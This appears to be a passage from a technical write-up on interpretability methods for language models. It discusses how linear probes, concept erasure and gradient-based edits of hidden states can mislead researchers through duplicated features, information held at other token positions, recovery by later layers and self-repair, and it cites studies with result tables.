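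Spare copies are a greater problem for a GBI with a single probe than for many linear methods. INLP and AlterRep train a new probe after removing each direction, so they can find a copy that the first probe missed. A difference in means includes every copy whose average differs between singular and plural. FGSM is partly protected because it moves a copy by the full ε even when the probe gives that copy a tiny weight, but the copy moves the wrong way if the weight has the wrong sign.

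Dropout can worsen the problem of correlated properties. The grammatical number of "keys" partly predicts that of "boy", so dropout encourages the probe to use both. Adding dropout is therefore a reason to measure selectivity again.

### Accurate probes that miss what larger models use

Recent work on larger models finds a related mismatch. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from hidden states in Llama-2-7B. They then swapped the part of the hidden state along each probe's direction between two people, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth followed:

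| Method | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The error was also 13.7 with no edit, so the most accurate probe gave no control over the answer. Ordinary least squares sets the weight on each principal direction to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 therefore gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 gets 0.25. As a result, coordinates that hardly vary and that the model doesn't use can dominate the probe's direction. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor.

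Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best result after the swap, so the ridge probe had an advantage, but the ordinary probe's failure doesn't depend on that choice. They didn't test neural network probes, but anyone building a GBI could try dropout and several regularisation strengths.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separated the features in Llama-3.2-1B that contribute only to a probe's output from those that contribute only to the model's answer. Removing the probe's features changed none of the model's top predictions, while removing the answer's features changed all of them and left the probe's score close to normal. Some of this contrast is expected because of how the features were selected, but it shows how little a probe's score can reveal about an edit's effect on the model.

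### Copies at other tokens

A model can also hold the same information at several tokens. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used a reflection much like AlterRep's to reverse the subject's number in BERT. They measured how often the model then preferred the wrong form, "is" or "are":

| Edit | Wrong verb form |
|---|---|
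| None | 8.3% |
| Layer 8, subject token only | 42.5% |
| Layer 8, all tokens | 84.6% |
| Layer 12, token at the gap | 92.4% |

The result depended on whether another word revealed the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" does, and editing only the subject token in any layer up to the sixth made nearly every verb wrong. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. Editing "author" had no effect in these sentences, and neither did editing both "author" and "admires", because BERT had already spread the information to other positions.

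An edit to one token can therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use number, whichever method computes the edit. One sign of this problem is that the edit works only in sentences without a second cue. Editing every token tests for it and needn't cause much extra damage. When Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Edits along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 52.8 times as high on average.

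An edit's success also depends on the token position where the probe was trained. In layers 10 to 12, edits based on probes trained at the subject token had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen applied them to every token. The edit in layer 12 worked when they trained the probes at the gap instead.

### Recovery after an edit

Later layers can rebuild a property from other tokens or from traces left in the edited hidden state. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible to BERT, removing the information from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points when it was removed from the later layers.

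When words were hidden, by contrast, removing part-of-speech information from the second layer left probes on later layers with only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, close to the 32 percent from always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues leave the explanation open. One possible reason is that a visible word's identity usually reveals its part of speech, so later layers can recover it, whereas a hidden word's part of speech has to be inferred from context.

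These tests may overstate how much the model itself recovers, because the new probes were trained on edited hidden states. Validation probes trained on unedited hidden states are a closer check. If they predict the new value at the edited layer but the old value three layers later, the model has probably undone the edit.

Linear erasure allows this kind of recovery. Suppose erasure leaves plural subjects at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular subjects at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the hidden states meet LEACE's condition, but a subject is still plural exactly when its two coordinates have the same sign. A small neural network can check this, and so could a later layer. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that INLP and RLACE have the same limitation.

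One failed probe is not enough to rule out nonlinear recovery. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) attributes some earlier failures to probes that were hard to train, although the information was still there. Its tests use a neural network with three random starts and another kind of nonlinear classifier with seven settings.

Counterfactual edits, including GBIs, should be less affected than removal when later layers recover evidence for the old value, because the new value can outweigh that evidence. A reflection can outweigh evidence that INLP missed in the same way. A GBI that barely crosses the probe's boundary benefits little from this.

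### Self-repair

Models can also compensate when researchers disable one of their components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer led another to increase its contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot the original effect.

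Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how much this can hide. In the Mary-and-John task, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help produce the right name. That name's lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and disabling all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. They check for backups by measuring each remaining component's effect before and after disabling the main ones and looking for effects that grow. In all eight other models they tested, using this check to complete partial accounts of a task worked better than adding random components.

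Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the compensating parts are already active before the intervention. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Other parts of the model normally opposed those neurons. When the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, the opposition shrank in proportion, and when they reversed the signal far enough, the opposition turned into support for the original answer. The response was roughly linear in 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, though some of these reinforced the signal instead of opposing it.

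The compensation matters for GBIs because it followed swaps to the opposite value as well as deletions. Within the normal range of activations, it would grow in proportion to the strength of the edit. The change in the model's answer can then understate how much the model relies on the property, even if the edit is perfect.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a more general form of opposition in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. Each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, and the reversal was larger when that contribution was stronger. The researchers suggest this may be why steering often needs very large edits. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, so an edit that persists through GPT-2's layers may fade in Llama 3. But none of these studies tested a GBI, and an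 edit to the hidden state may not trigger the same response as a change to one component.

### What editing only the final layer gives up

Editing only the final layer leaves no later layer to recover the property, but the model has done most of its computation by then. *MetaOthello* reports an edit that converts hidden states from one version of Othello to another. When the edit was applied in the first seven layers, later layers processed the converted state normally, and the edit worked throughout the game. In the eighth and last layer, it worked well for the first prediction but less well as the game went on, because it could only relabel an answer that the model had computed under the original rules.

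In the agreement task, editing the final layer's hidden state can show that the verb depends on something in it, but not whether the model used the subject's number in the middle layers to work out the verb. Correlated properties, or a second copy of a property within that hidden state, can also distort the result, so the interventional probe still needs balanced data and a comparison with a version that uses dropout.
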